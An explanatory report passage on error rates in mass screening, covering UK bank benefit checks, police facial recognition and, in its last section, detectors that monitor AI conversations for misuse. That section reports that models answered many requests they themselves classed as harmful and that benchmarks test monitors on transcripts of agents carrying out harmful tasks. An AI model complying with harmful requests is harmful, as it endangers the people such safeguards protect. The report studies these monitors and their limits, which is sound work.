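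The targets are much more common than in most mass screening. In a 2022 test, a bank found 713,000 accounts receiving these benefits. About 60,000 (8%) appeared to break the savings rule, and 3,000 appeared to break the rule on time abroad.

The software is unlikely to misread a balance, but a large balance does not always mean the claim is wrong. Some compensation payments don't count towards the limit, for example, and an account holder may be looking after someone else's money. The law also forbids DWP from giving banks claimants' names. This protects privacy, but it means banks will report some landlords and carers who merely receive a claimant's payments, and DWP will have to discard their details.

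DWP expects the checks to identify 50,000 to 100,000 overpayments a year when all the banks take part, and to save about £500 million a year. The one bank in the 2022 test had 63,000 flagged accounts, so most flags nationwide will probably not lead to a new correction. The comparison is rough because the first search will find cases that have built up over years. Parallel Parliament's *Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Bill (Second sitting) Debate* (2025) records a witness for the banks telling MPs in February 2025 that the industry had not yet analysed how the criteria would apply to its customers.

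The safeguards address several of the failures in Michigan. Staff must make every decision that affects a benefit, and must consider all the relevant information DWP holds before suspending a payment. Banks may not send details of what people buy. DWP will start with a few banks and adjust the criteria to reduce false positives. An independent reviewer will report to Parliament every year.

The safeguards are weakest after a claimant is flagged. Sullivan notes in *Benefits and banks*, an article for the Child Poverty Action Group, that the Act doesn't require DWP to contact claimants before suspending their payments, and that claimants can't appeal against a suspension but can only go to court or ask the department to reverse it. The independent reviewer will judge whether the bank checks find incorrect payments, but not how well the department's ordinary procedures treat the people flagged.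 The government does not intend to publish the exact criteria for the checks, which makes them harder to evade but also harder for outsiders to test.

### Who pays for errors, and what the software learns

| Screening | Follow-up | When a wrong alert comes to light | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card payments | A text message or call | Often within minutes | The bank |
| Money laundering | Staff review and a report to the authorities | Rarely | The customer and the bank |
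| MiDAS | None when the computer decided alone | After months or years | The claimant |
| Smart Check | An investigation | When the investigation ends | The applicant |
| UK bank checks | Staff compare records and may contact the claimant | When those enquiries end | The claimant, if payments stop |

A card company that sets its threshold by its own costs will take some account of its customers' interests because they can leave, but benefit claimants can't switch to another agency. If stopping an overpayment saves a government £1,000 and a wrong flag costs it £50 in staff time, the cost formula gives a threshold of about a 5% chance of overpayment. If a wrong flag also does £500 of harm to the claimant, the threshold should be about 35%. An agency that leaves out this harm will flag too many people while appearing to save money.

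Reviews with low precision can still save a lot of money. In Britain's Targeted Case Review programme, staff at the Department for Work and Pensions check Universal Credit claims. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) reports that 20% of the claims reviewed in 2024–25 were incorrect, so four in five people reviewed had a correct claim. The programme saved an estimated £581 million over three years.

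Benefit agencies also get worse feedback than card companies. A cardholder who spots a strange payment will usually report it whether or not the software flagged it, but nobody reports an overpayment the agency missed. Past investigations can therefore give a misleading picture of who makes mistakes.

Suppose two districts each have 10,000 claimants, and 5% of the claims in each district are incorrect. Staff check 2,000 claimants at random in the first district and find 100 errors. They check 1,000 in the second and find 50. A model that treats all unchecked claims as correct will learn that the first district is twice as risky. If the agency then sends more investigators there, they will find still more errors, which will seem to confirm the model's result.

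Amsterdam avoided that mistake by training only on people whom staff had investigated. But those people were not typical of applicants, and the city admitted that deciding who was "investigation worthy" involved subjective judgement. Adjusting the weights could balance the results for some groups in the old data, but could not fix incorrect labels.

An agency can get better labels by checking a random sample of claims, including those the model rates as low-risk. The sample would also show when the model is going out of date. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports that a model DWP has used since 2021 to screen requests for advance payments has brought minimal financial return, and that the department now admits it needs retraining. If 5% of claims are wrong, 95% of the people checked at random will have done nothing wrong. The agency can keep the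 burden on them small by continuing to pay them during the check.

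## What happens after an alert: review, follow-up and cost

A wrong alert does little harm if someone corrects it before anyone acts on it. Most operators therefore add at least one more check, such as a second look at the photographs, a phone call or a request for identity documents. A check helps more if it brings new evidence and if staff have time to do it properly.

### How each check changes the odds

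Bayes' rule extends to any number of checks. Let r₁ and f₁ be the recall and false positive rate of the software. Let r₂ be the share of flagged targets whom the second check confirms, and f₂ the share of flagged non-targets whom it wrongly confirms. Then:

odds after two tests = [b / (1 − b)] × [r₁ / f₁] × [r₂ / f₂]

In the earlier example of one million people, the second test confirmed 90% of flagged targets and 1% of flagged non-targets, so it multiplied the odds that an alert was correct by 90. The 80 correct and 1,000 wrong alerts (odds of 1 to 12.5) became 72 correct and 10 wrong (about 7 to 1). A third check would multiply the odds again by its own ratio of these two rates.

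The second check also lowers recall from 80% to 72%, because it rejects eight real targets. It can't recover the 20 targets the software missed. Four checks in a row that each pass 90% of targets would lose about a third of them.

The rates r₂ and f₂ must describe people the software has already flagged. Rates measured on the general public are a fair substitute only if the two tests are independent. With faces they usually are not, because a non-target wrongly flagged by the first test is more likely than other non-targets to be wrongly flagged by the second.

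### When the reviewer repeats the software's mistake

Suppose an officer comparing two photographs would wrongly accept 1% of random pairs of strangers as a match. The software, however, picks out the passers-by who most resemble someone on the list, and the officer might wrongly accept 30% of these look-alikes. The table shows the effect, again with illustrative figures.

| Checks after the software's alert | Correct | Wrong | Precision | Recall |
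|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 1,000 | 7% | 80% |
| One officer, who accepts 1% of wrong matches | 72 | 10 | 88% | 72% |
| One officer, who accepts 30% of wrong matches | 72 | 300 | 19% | 72% |
| A second officer, who makes exactly the same judgements | 72 | 300 | 19% | 72% |
| A second officer, whose errors are independent of the first's | 65 | 90 | 42% | 65% |
| The first officer, then an identity check that confirms 95% of targets and 1% of others | 68 | 3 | 96% | 68% |

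A second opinion on the same two pictures may add almost nothing. The identity check works much better because a name or a document is a different kind of evidence. But the police can only get that evidence by stopping people, so they have to stop 300 innocent people to reach that 96%.

The Met's early trials give a rough idea of how well officers review alerts in practice. Of the 42 alerts that Fussey and Murray counted, officers rejected 16 on sight and accepted 14 that later proved wrong. Identity checks on the street separated those 14 from the eight correct matches. Officers lost the other four people, whom the calculation below excludes, in the crowd. Even if all 16 rejections were right, officers accepted 14 of the 30 wrong matches (47%), so their review multiplied the odds that a match was correct by only about 2.1, compared with 90 in the optimistic example.

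Those officers were reviewing matches from older software set to a loose threshold, so many of the wrong matches should have been easy to spot. Better software makes fewer wrong matches, but the people it does wrongly match may look more like the person on the watchlist, which makes the errors harder for a reviewer to catch too.

### When alerts outrun the staff

A review team can keep up only if

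alerts per day × minutes per review ≤ reviewers × working minutes per day

Suppose the system in the example raises its 1,080 alerts every day and each takes five minutes to review, for a total of 90 hours of work. Fifteen reviewers who each spend six hours a day on alerts could just get through them all. Ten could review only 720, and the other 360 would join a queue.

| Working days since the start | Alerts waiting | Time needed to clear them |
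|---|---|---|
| 1 | 360 | Half a day |
| 5 | 1,800 | 2.5 days |
| 20 | 7,200 | 10 days |

After a month at this rate, a new alert waits two working weeks for review. The operator can accept the delay, raise the threshold or spend less time on each review. The next table compares these choices over one day. It assumes that a higher threshold would give 75 correct alerts and 645 wrong ones, and that hurried reviewers confirm 80% of correct alerts and 3% of wrong ones.

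| Choice | Minutes per review | Targets confirmed | Innocent people confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hire five more reviewers | 5 | 72 | 10 |
| Raise the threshold | 5 | 68 | 6 |
| Review faster | 3.3 | 64 | 30 |
| Let the queue grow | 5 | 48 | 7 |

Raising the threshold works best here among the choices that need no new staff, because it drops the alerts with the lowest scores. Reviewing the highest scores first and letting the rest expire would have the same effect. This advantage disappears if the scores are only weakly related to whether alerts are correct. Faster review would probably tempt a manager most, since it leaves the threshold unchanged and creates no backlog, but it triples the number of innocent people who go on to the next stage.

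Having just enough staff is also not enough, because alerts arrive irregularly. In the simplest queueing model, with one reviewer, random arrivals and widely varying review times, the average wait is

wait = minutes per review × u / (1 − u)

where u is the share of the time the reviewer is busy. With five-minute reviews, an alert waits five minutes on average if the reviewer is busy half the time, 20 minutes at 80% and 95 minutes at 95%. A bank can hold a payment for that long, but a passer-by is out of reach within a minute or so. Street cameras therefore need officers who spend most of their time waiting. At about ten alerts per deployment, the Met can manage this.

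Searches of the police database for a suspect's face produce far more work. *Facial recognition technology* (CaraComp, 2026), published by a vendor of face comparison software, cites inspectors' figures of 291,341 searches by UK police in the year to March 2026. Of these, 74% returned at least one possible match, which leaves about 216,000 searches to review. At ten minutes each, a first look would occupy about 24 full-time staff, assuming 1,500 working hours a year. An hour of further enquiries on each would occupy about 144, or three or four for each of the 43 forces in England and Wales. The workload is substantial but not impossible, so when police skip these checks, a shortage of staff is unlikely to be the only reason.

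Most possible matches probably don't help an investigation. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* reports that almost 98% of searches in Scotland produce no match or intelligence lead. The Scottish and UK percentages may cover different stages of the process, so the difference between them doesn't measure how many matches reviewers reject.

### People miss rare targets

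Reviewers also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In the best-known experiment, which Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner published in 2005, volunteers searched images in a simulated airport baggage screening task. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* recounts that the share of targets they missed rose fourfold when the researchers cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%.

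Later experiments found the same effect with simpler tasks, such as looking for a T among Ls. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more of the targets when 10% or fewer of the images contain one. Training does not remove the problem. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in radiologists, TSA officers and drivers looking for road hazards.

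Professional searchers also miss many targets, up to 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. These figures don't isolate the effect of rarity, since a screener may miss a weapon because it was well hidden. Measuring that effect requires comparing the same people at two target rates.

Part of the explanation is that people become more willing to answer "no". A review of baggage research, *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, describes how, when targets are rare, people find fewer of them, raise fewer false alarms and decide sooner that nothing is there. They also look directly at fewer objects in each image. This resembles raising a threshold unintentionally.

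Attention matters too. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and tracked how often their minds wandered. As the title indicates, they attribute most misses of the rarer targets to mind wandering. If they are right, telling reviewers to be stricter or more lenient would not solve the problem.

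Few remedies have worked. Wolfe and colleagues later tried several changes, including having two people search together, forcing slower answers and adding common targets alongside the rare ones. The only change that helped was interrupting the work with short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether their answers were correct, but this also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tested planting known targets among the real cases and found that this did not improve detection over having two people screen each image.

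#### What this means for reviewing alerts

The software makes the reviewer's job easier by making targets less rare. In the example, only one in 10,000 people screened is a target, but 80 of the 1,080 alerts are correct, so about 7% of the alerts the reviewer checks are for real targets. Volunteers still do badly when targets are that rare. If the reviewer rejected 40% of the real targets instead of 10%, only 48 of the original 100 would remain, and the whole process would have a recall of 48%, compared with 80% for the software alone.

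In London, by contrast, more than 99% of the Met's recent alerts were recorded as correct, so officers rarely encounter a wrong match. The same habit of giving the usual answer would lead them to accept one when it appears. Users may therefore become less likely to notice a mistake as the software improves.

It is still uncertain how strong this effect is among police officers. Most of the experiments involve finding an object in a cluttered picture, whereas an officer compares two faces that the software has already paired. *Determinants of Face Recognition* explains that researchers vary how often the right person is present in face recognition tests because a police line-up may not include the culprit. But choosing from a line-up differs from checking an alert, since the alert suggests an answer. A force could measure the effect directly by adding known wrong matches to its officers' alerts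 during training and counting how many they accept.

### Leads treated as evidence

Police rules in Britain treat a database match as intelligence, a lead that officers must check before acting on it. After the National Physical Laboratory found bias in the database software, the government said in its *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55* that it was confident training and procedures protected the public from it. The government nevertheless asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to look into the matter.

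The inspectorate's report, published in November 2026, gives reason to doubt that confidence. Some investigators did not know that the results were "intelligence rather than evidence", according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage. Others knew but made too few enquiries before acting. In a small number of cases, officers relied so heavily on a match that they took inappropriate action. An error rate can't be calculated from "some" and "a small number", but these cases show that the second stage of screening sometimes doesn't happen at all.

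Inspectors also found faults earlier in the process. Some users searched with blurred pictures or pictures of several faces, and police had kept custody photographs that they should have deleted. These extra photographs create extra false matches, according to the formula for watchlist size, and put the people pictured in them at risk.

Poor records make such errors hard to correct. CaraComp notes that the police do not always log their searches, so a person could become a suspect without any record of why. A defence lawyer who doesn't know the case began with a face match can't ask how good the match was. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's privacy regulator, has audited police use of the technology. Muncaster (2026) reports weaker compliance for database searches than for live cameras in *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll*.

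Pete Fussey, who co-wrote the 2019 report on the Met's trials, responded to the inspectors by saying that the law requires meaningful human scrutiny. Ben Russell, who leads on facial recognition for the National Police Chiefs' Council, said that the police remained committed to responsible use. The inspectors want a clearer legal framework and stronger national standards. A week before their report came out, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced new safeguards and an independent watchdog.

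The same mistake has led to wrongful arrests in the United States. *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) describes Florida police who treated possible matches as probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest, when they should have investigated further.

### The stop near London Bridge

On 23 February 2024 the Met's cameras near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, a volunteer with a group that supports young people affected by violence, to a watchlist photograph of his brother. Officers stopped Thompson, questioned him and asked him to prove who he was. When he declined to give fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him, according to the High Court of Justice's *Press Summary* (2026).

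In Big Brother Watch's *Met Police face major legal challenge over use of live facial recognition*, Thompson says officers held him for almost 30 minutes and kept demanding his fingerprints although he had shown them several identity documents. The group's director, Silkie Carlo, brought the court case with him.

A wanted man's brother is close to the worst case for staged screening. The family resemblance that misled the software could also mislead an officer, and brothers may share a surname or an address. Documents are still useful evidence. Suppose an officer is 90% sure of a match, and the person then produces papers that an innocent man would be 50 times as likely to carry as the wanted man. The officer should now be only about 15% sure, but the check can't help if the officer gives the papers too little weight.

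Thompson said the stop also left him distressed, angry and afraid that it would happen again. That fear is reasonable, because a system that wrongly matches one brother to the other once may do so every time. TSA keeps a list of cleared travellers to deal with repeated misidentification, but a police force that did the same with faces would have to store the biometric data of innocent people.

#### The court case

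Thompson and Carlo argued that the Met's policy gave officers too much freedom to decide where to use the cameras and whom to look for. Two judges dismissed the claim on 21 April 2026. They found that the policy limits deployments to three situations (crime or missing-person hotspots, protective security operations, and places where specific intelligence suggests a wanted person will be). It also sets criteria for watchlists and requires senior officers to authorise each deployment. The judges concluded that neither claimant's human rights had been breached.

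The ruling is limited in scope. The claim covered the policy the Met adopted in September 2024, nearly seven months after it stopped Thompson, but not earlier versions. The claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate or bring a separate challenge under equality law. The judges said they were not concerned with the merits of the technology and refused to admit expert reports on its reach and effectiveness. In *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, Page (2026) also concludes that the narrow challenge left significant questions unanswered.

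The claimants intend to appeal, according to Big Brother Watch's *Responding to live facial recognition judgment*. South East Londoner cites research which found that even a correct match does not by itself give British police reasonable grounds for suspicion, so the person has no legal duty to cooperate because of the match alone. Someone threatened with arrest may find it hard to rely on that.

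### Burden per useful detection

To compare screening systems, an operator needs to set the harm from wrong alerts against what the system adds:

burden per useful detection = (wrong alerts × cost of each) / (correct detections × share that would not have happened anyway)

When alerts go through several stages, the numerator is the sum of the costs at each stage. The next table applies the measure to the earlier example, assuming that a desk review takes five minutes, a mistaken stop takes 30 minutes of someone's time, and the police would have found half of the 72 confirmed targets anyway.

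| | Officer accepts 1% of wrong matches | Officer accepts 30% of wrong matches |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent people reviewed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Innocent people stopped | 10 | 300 |
| Useful detections | 36 | 36 |
| Staff time on wrong alerts, per useful detection | 139 minutes | 139 minutes |
| Innocent people's time, per useful detection | 8 minutes | 250 minutes |

The software is identical in both columns. A better review reduces the burden on the public 30-fold, while the desk work stays the same. (The figures leave out the time of the officers who make the stops.)

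The burden per useful detection depends just as much on the denominator, which counts only targets the police would not have found anyway. If the police would have found 95% of the targets anyway, the useful detections would fall from 36 to fewer than four and every burden in the table would rise tenfold. Yet operators usually publish total arrests, which include people whom officers would have caught by other means. During the railway pilot, for example, officers arrested four wanted people without any help from the cameras.

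By this measure, false alerts are a small part of the burden in London. Suppose each of the Met's ten false alerts in 2024–25 had led to a stop as long as Thompson's, and half of the 962 arrests would not otherwise have happened. Innocent people would then have lost about 37 seconds for each additional arrest. However, 1,105 correct alerts also ended without an arrest. If each of those took ten minutes, they would add 23 minutes per additional arrest, or nearly 40 times as much. Some of these stops were useful, such as checks on people under court orders, so not all of that time should count as a burden. The estimate also leaves out any loss of privacy from more than three million scans.

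The share of arrests that would have happened anyway is the least certain number in the calculation. Zoë Garbett, a Green politician in Hackney in east London, complained to South East Londoner that there has been little cost-benefit analysis of the technology. A force could get a fair estimate by listing suitable places and dates, choosing half of them at random for the cameras and sending the same number of officers without cameras to the rest. It could then compare arrests of people on the watchlist over the following month to see how many the cameras added and how many they only brought forward. The distinction matters because arresting someone three weeks earlier is a smaller gain than arresting someone officers would never have found.

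Averages can also hide who is most affected. Thirty minutes for one man and ten seconds each for 180 people add up to the same total, but only the first involves a threat of arrest. An operator should therefore publish the number of serious outcomes, such as mistaken stops and arrests, alongside the average, and show whether they repeatedly affect the same people or groups.

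## Monitoring AI users for misuse: detectors and their error rates

AI companies screen conversations for users seeking help with weapons, cyberattacks and violence. A detector can stop an answer while the model is writing it, or it can send the conversation to staff, who may act against the account. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists both blocking safeguards and monitoring among the company's methods. Wrongly stopping an answer annoys the user, but a wrong referral lets a stranger read a private conversation and can lead to a ban or a police report, which the next section covers.

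Companies also train their models to refuse harmful requests, but refusals are unreliable. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered about 30% of the requests that it correctly classified as harmful when asked separately. The figure for Mistral Large was over 50%. Both models are now old, but such failures explain why companies add a separate detector.

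### What the detectors read

A text classifier is a language model that reads a conversation and returns a verdict or a score for how harmful it is. The simplest version is a general-purpose model instructed to answer "harmful" or "harmless". Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are more specialised. Their developers write rules about what is allowed, generate artificial examples from the rules and train a model on those examples to filter requests and answers.

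Running text classifiers on every conversation is expensive. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) notes that checking each one with a second, equally capable model could double the cost.

A probe takes much less computation. As a language model processes each token (a word or part of a word), it computes thousands of internal numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that turns these numbers into a harm score. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds little work. In tests by Anthropic, the simplest kind of probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations, did as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the main model.

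*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe for Beam, a model from Reflection AI. The probe has about 350,000 parameters and keeps a running memory of the conversation, so its score at each token also depends on what came before. It can raise an alert partway through a request. With 64 people using the model at once and an extra chip for the probe, output slowed by 0.6%.

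Probes can also select conversations for a check that takes more computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), from Anthropic, describes a system in which a light classifier screens every exchange and a more accurate one examines only those it flags. A flag at the first stage doesn't block anything, so the company can set that stage to flag far more exchanges than it would be willing to refuse. The design cut computation by a factor of 5.4 while remaining about as hard to defeat.

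Google's version relies more on the probe. A low score clears the prompt, a high score flags it, and only uncertain cases go to a larger model. In Google's tests, sending about 8% of prompts to the larger model produced fewer errors than using either the probe or the larger model alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost of using the larger model for everything. The margins of error overlapped, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

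### Setting the threshold

Alfano and colleagues set the probe's threshold according to the rate of false alarms they would accept. They ran the probe on 3,846 harmless traces, which are complete records of an AI agent's work, including the user's requests, the model's reasoning and its use of software tools. They chose one threshold that flagged at most 5% of these traces and a stricter one that flagged at most 1%. They counted whole traces because a single false alarm can interrupt a harmless session.

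Kramár and colleagues at Google instead minimised a weighted sum of errors, giving the false positive rate on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of the miss rate on attacks. Because the weights apply to rates, and harmless prompts vastly outnumber attacks, one missed attack still counts far more than one false alarm. It counts about 1,000 times as much if one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, and about 100,000 times as much if one in a million is.

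Google gave false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions one twenty-fifth of the weight it gave false alarms on ordinary prompts, so it was willing to inconvenience people who ask about security to catch more attacks.

### Published error rates

The probe for Beam has the most detailed figures. Alfano and colleagues split each trace into chunks of one request, action or explanation, and had a language model label each chunk as harmful or harmless. The next table gives the results for both thresholds.

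| Unit | Harmful cases caught, strict | Harmful cases caught, loose | Harmless cases flagged, strict | Harmless cases flagged, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chunk of a trace | 65.0% | 93.1% | 1.6% | 10.8% |
| Whole trace | 80.2% | 94.1% | 0.98% | 5.4% |
| Single cybersecurity request | 67.6% | 78.7% | 2.0% | 5.7% |
| Ordinary coding session | not tested | not tested | 0.09% | 0.56% |

The paper's main claim is that the probe catches 93.1% of harmful chunks when set to flag at most 5% of harmless traces. The first figure is a share of chunks and the second is a share of whole traces. At the same threshold, the probe flags 10.8% of harmless chunks, mostly because it often flags harmless parts of harmful traces. It flagged 21% of those parts, compared with 0.8% of chunks in traces that were harmless throughout. Some of the flags in harmful traces may be correct, since the researchers looked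 at flagged chunks from these traces and thought many contained harm that the labelling model had missed.

The choice of unit also affects comparisons between detectors. A text monitor built on the general-purpose model Kimi K3 caught 72.7% of harmful chunks at the loose setting, far fewer than the probe, but it flagged 92.6% of harmful traces, almost as many as the probe's 94.1%. The probe is much better at finding where the harm occurs, which matters for stopping an answer in time, but the two are nearly equal for deciding which conversations staff should read.

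In 28% of the harmful traces, even the probe raised its first alert only after the first harmful chunk, and in another 6% it raised no alert.

The lowest false positive rates come from 3,217 ordinary coding sessions. The probe flagged 18 of them at the loose threshold and three at the strict one. With only three errors, the long-run rate at the strict threshold could be anywhere from about one in 5,000 sessions to one in 370.

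About 45% of the traces in the main test contained harm, so 93% of the traces the probe flagged were harmful. If only one session in 10,000 were harmful and the rest resembled the ordinary coding sessions, fewer than 2% of flagged sessions would be harmful.

#### Google's probe

Google tested its detectors on prompts rather than traces. The table compares Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model used as a text classifier, with the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected.

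| Kind of prompt | Error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short coding prompts | Wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Very long coding prompts | Wrongly flagged | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless questions about cybersecurity | Wrongly flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless long conversations about cybersecurity | Wrongly flagged | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Short attack requests | Missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
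| Attacks that develop over a conversation | Missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks that another model had disguised | Missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

Neither detector is better in every respect. Both flag harmless security questions at least nine times as often as short coding prompts, so a company's overall false positive rate depends heavily on how many of its users work in security.

#### Refusals in real traffic

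A test on prepared examples can't measure how often a detector interrupts ordinary customers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on real traffic. Anthropic's first version, published in 2025, increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points. Both figures are shares of all traffic, so they include correct refusals. But if harmful requests are very rare, nearly all of the 0.05% must be false alarms.

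Outsiders can't easily check such figures. Mariaccia and colleagues could not test the detectors that large AI companies use, because the companies don't make them available. They instead compared general-purpose models with products that anyone can install or buy. When simply asked whether a prompt was harmful, GPT-4 caught about 87% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless ones. NeMo, the best of the specialised products, wrongly flagged 19% of harmless prompts. The models are out of date, but the difference shows that one detector's error rate is a poor predictor of another's.

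### Flags on requests that the model refuses

A monitor may flag a conversation in which the model was about to refuse anyway. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested this with pairs of artificial transcripts. In one transcript, an AI agent goes along with a harmful request. The other is identical up to the agent's first harmful step, where the agent refuses instead.

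The researchers set each monitor's threshold to flag no more than 10% of ordinary harmless transcripts. With most of the ten models they tried, the monitors flagged 28% to 48% of the transcripts in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. One monitor that read the whole conversation gave the refusals very high suspicion scores, apparently because they mentioned the harmful act.

Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false positives because the agent did nothing harmful. That makes sense for a system meant to stop harmful answers. But a company looking for dangerous users could reasonably count the same flags as correct, because the user did ask for help with something harmful. The 28% to 48% range is therefore a poor estimate of how often monitors accuse innocent people.

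Many alerts on harmful transcripts also came too early. On multi-step tasks, the monitor that read the whole conversation flagged 96% of harmful transcripts, but at most 17% of its first flags fell between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the task. Nearly all the others came before that step. Telling the monitor to judge the agent's actions instead of the conversation's subject raised the share within that window to 43%, with almost no loss of recall.

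### A billion users

Suppose a company has a billion users, of whom one in a million is planning serious harm. A detector with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1% will flag 900 of the 1,000 people planning harm and about a million of the others. Only 0.09% of its flags will be correct.

Correct and wrong flags are equally common only if the false positive rate is about 0.00009%, or one wrong flag per 1.1 million harmless users. The table shows what the company gains as it approaches that rate, if recall stays at 90%.

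| False positive rate per user | Wrong flags | Correct flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 900 | 0.09% |
| 0.01% | 100,000 | 900 | 0.9% |
| 0.001% | 10,000 | 900 | 8% |
| 0.00009% | 900 | 900 | 50% |

Police cameras in London wrongly flagged about one face in 273,000 in 2026. Even that error rate would be too high for screening a billion users, because it would produce about 3,700 wrong flags and only 20% of all flags would be correct.

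A company would also struggle to prove that it had reached parity. By the rule of three, it would need to test the detector on about 3.3 million users without a false alarm, and to know that all of them were harmless. The test of the Beam probe used 3,217 coding sessions, about a thousandth of that number.

A large AI company can afford to have staff review a million flags. At five minutes per flag, the reviews take about 83,000 hours, or a year's work for 56 people. If a million flags came every week, the company would need about 2,900 people. An error rate per user is therefore incomplete unless it states the period it covers.

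The harder problem is that those reviewers might not learn enough in five minutes to recognize a dangerous conversation. They would see about 1,100 harmless conversations for every dangerous one, and people in search experiments start to miss targets that are far more common than that.

### How flags build up for each user

Most detectors judge messages, exchanges or sessions, and an active user produces many of them. Wrong flags add up over messages as false matches do over a watchlist. If each message has an independent chance q of a wrong flag, the chance of at least one in m messages is

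1 − (1 − q)^m

With a rate of 0.01% per message, someone who sends 1,000 messages has a 9.5% chance of a flag.

| Wrong flags per message | 100 messages | 1,000 messages | 10,000 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.001% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.0001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

The published rates look less impressive over many sessions. A programmer with 250 sessions a year would have a 75% chance of at least one false alarm at the Beam probe's measured rate of 0.56% per session, and about a 21% chance at the strict threshold. If all the refusals in Anthropic's 0.05% rate were errors and were spread evenly, someone who had 1,000 exchanges would have a 39% chance of at least one wrong refusal. Those odds are tolerable if the user only loses an answer, but not if each flag opens an investigation.

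If everyone sends 1,000 messages, limiting wrong flags to one harmless user in 1.1 million would require an error rate of about one in 1.1 billion messages.

#### When the same people are flagged repeatedly

Real errors fall unevenly across users. Suppose 1% of users do work that sounds dangerous, such as testing computer security, and the detector wrongly flags 1% of their messages and none of anyone else's. The average false alarm rate is still 0.01% per message. After 1,000 messages each, the detector would have flagged about 10 million of a billion users, instead of the 95 million the formula predicts. But those 10 million would include nearly everyone who does such work, with about ten flags each.

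This limits a natural remedy for false alarms, which is to act only on users with several flags. If errors were independent, requiring two flags instead of one would cut the share of harmless users affected after 1,000 messages from 9.5% to 0.5%. But it would barely help the security workers, whose repeated false alarms would make them look more suspicious than everyone else.

Screening many messages from each user also makes dangerous users easier to catch. A detector that flags only 30% of harmful messages would catch 97% of people who send ten of them, if its misses were independent. The misses probably aren't independent, because a person whose wording the detector misses once is likely to use similar wording again.

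### How common is serious misuse?

The one-in-a-million figure is an assumption, and published estimates of related behaviour are far higher. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether monitors can predict that an AI agent will do something unethical, assumes that 8% of user queries are malicious. It takes this figure from two collections of chatbot conversations published in 2023 and 2024 and uses it as the closest available substitute for the rate at which AI agents misbehave. In its example, a detector that is 90% accurate on both malicious and harmless queries would be correct in 44% of its flags.

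The 8% may be a reasonable rate for offensive or otherwise unacceptable messages. It can't be the share of users planning an attack, since that would be 80 million out of a billion.

Conversations that suggest a risk of suicide are also rare. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of people who used ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Among a billion weekly users, 0.15% would be 1.5 million people. These people are mainly at risk themselves rather than a danger to others, and someone flagged by mistake might only be shown a helpline number.

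The same detector, with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, would perform very differently at these base rates.

| Target | Base rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious queries, as assumed by *PreAct-Bench* | 8% of queries | 99% |
| Signs of suicidal planning or intent, OpenAI's estimate | 0.15% of weekly users | 57% |
| Planning serious harm, illustrative | 0.0001% of users | 0.09% |

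Claims about how many misuse flags are correct therefore mean little without a definition of misuse. A company can raise its published precision by counting rude or mildly forbidden requests as misuse, even if its detector gets no better at finding people who plan attacks.

#### Detectors also distort the estimates

Companies usually have to estimate prevalence with the same kind of software whose errors are in question. If the true base rate is b, the share of users flagged is

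a = br + (1 − b)f

where r is recall and f is the false positive rate. Solving for the base rate gives

b = (a − f) / (r − f)

If a detector with 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate had flagged 0.15% of users, the true base rate would be about 0.06%. OpenAI warned that such conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the numbers significantly.

For very rare targets, the correction becomes impossible in practice. This detector would flag 0.10009% of users if one in a million were dangerous, and 0.1% if none were. The company would have to know its false positive rate to within a thousandth of its value to tell these cases apart. Investigating a random sample of flags would help more, since it could reveal how many are correct, but reviewers would have to examine thousands to find a handful of real cases.

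Tests on small samples have the same weakness. *PreAct-Bench* reports that every case GPT-5.4 flagged was correct, even after adjusting to the 8% base rate, although the model missed 31% of unethical cases. The benchmark has only about 1,000 cases, so the true false positive rate could be as high as 0.3%. At a base rate of one in a million, that could mean more than 4,000 wrong flags for every correct one.

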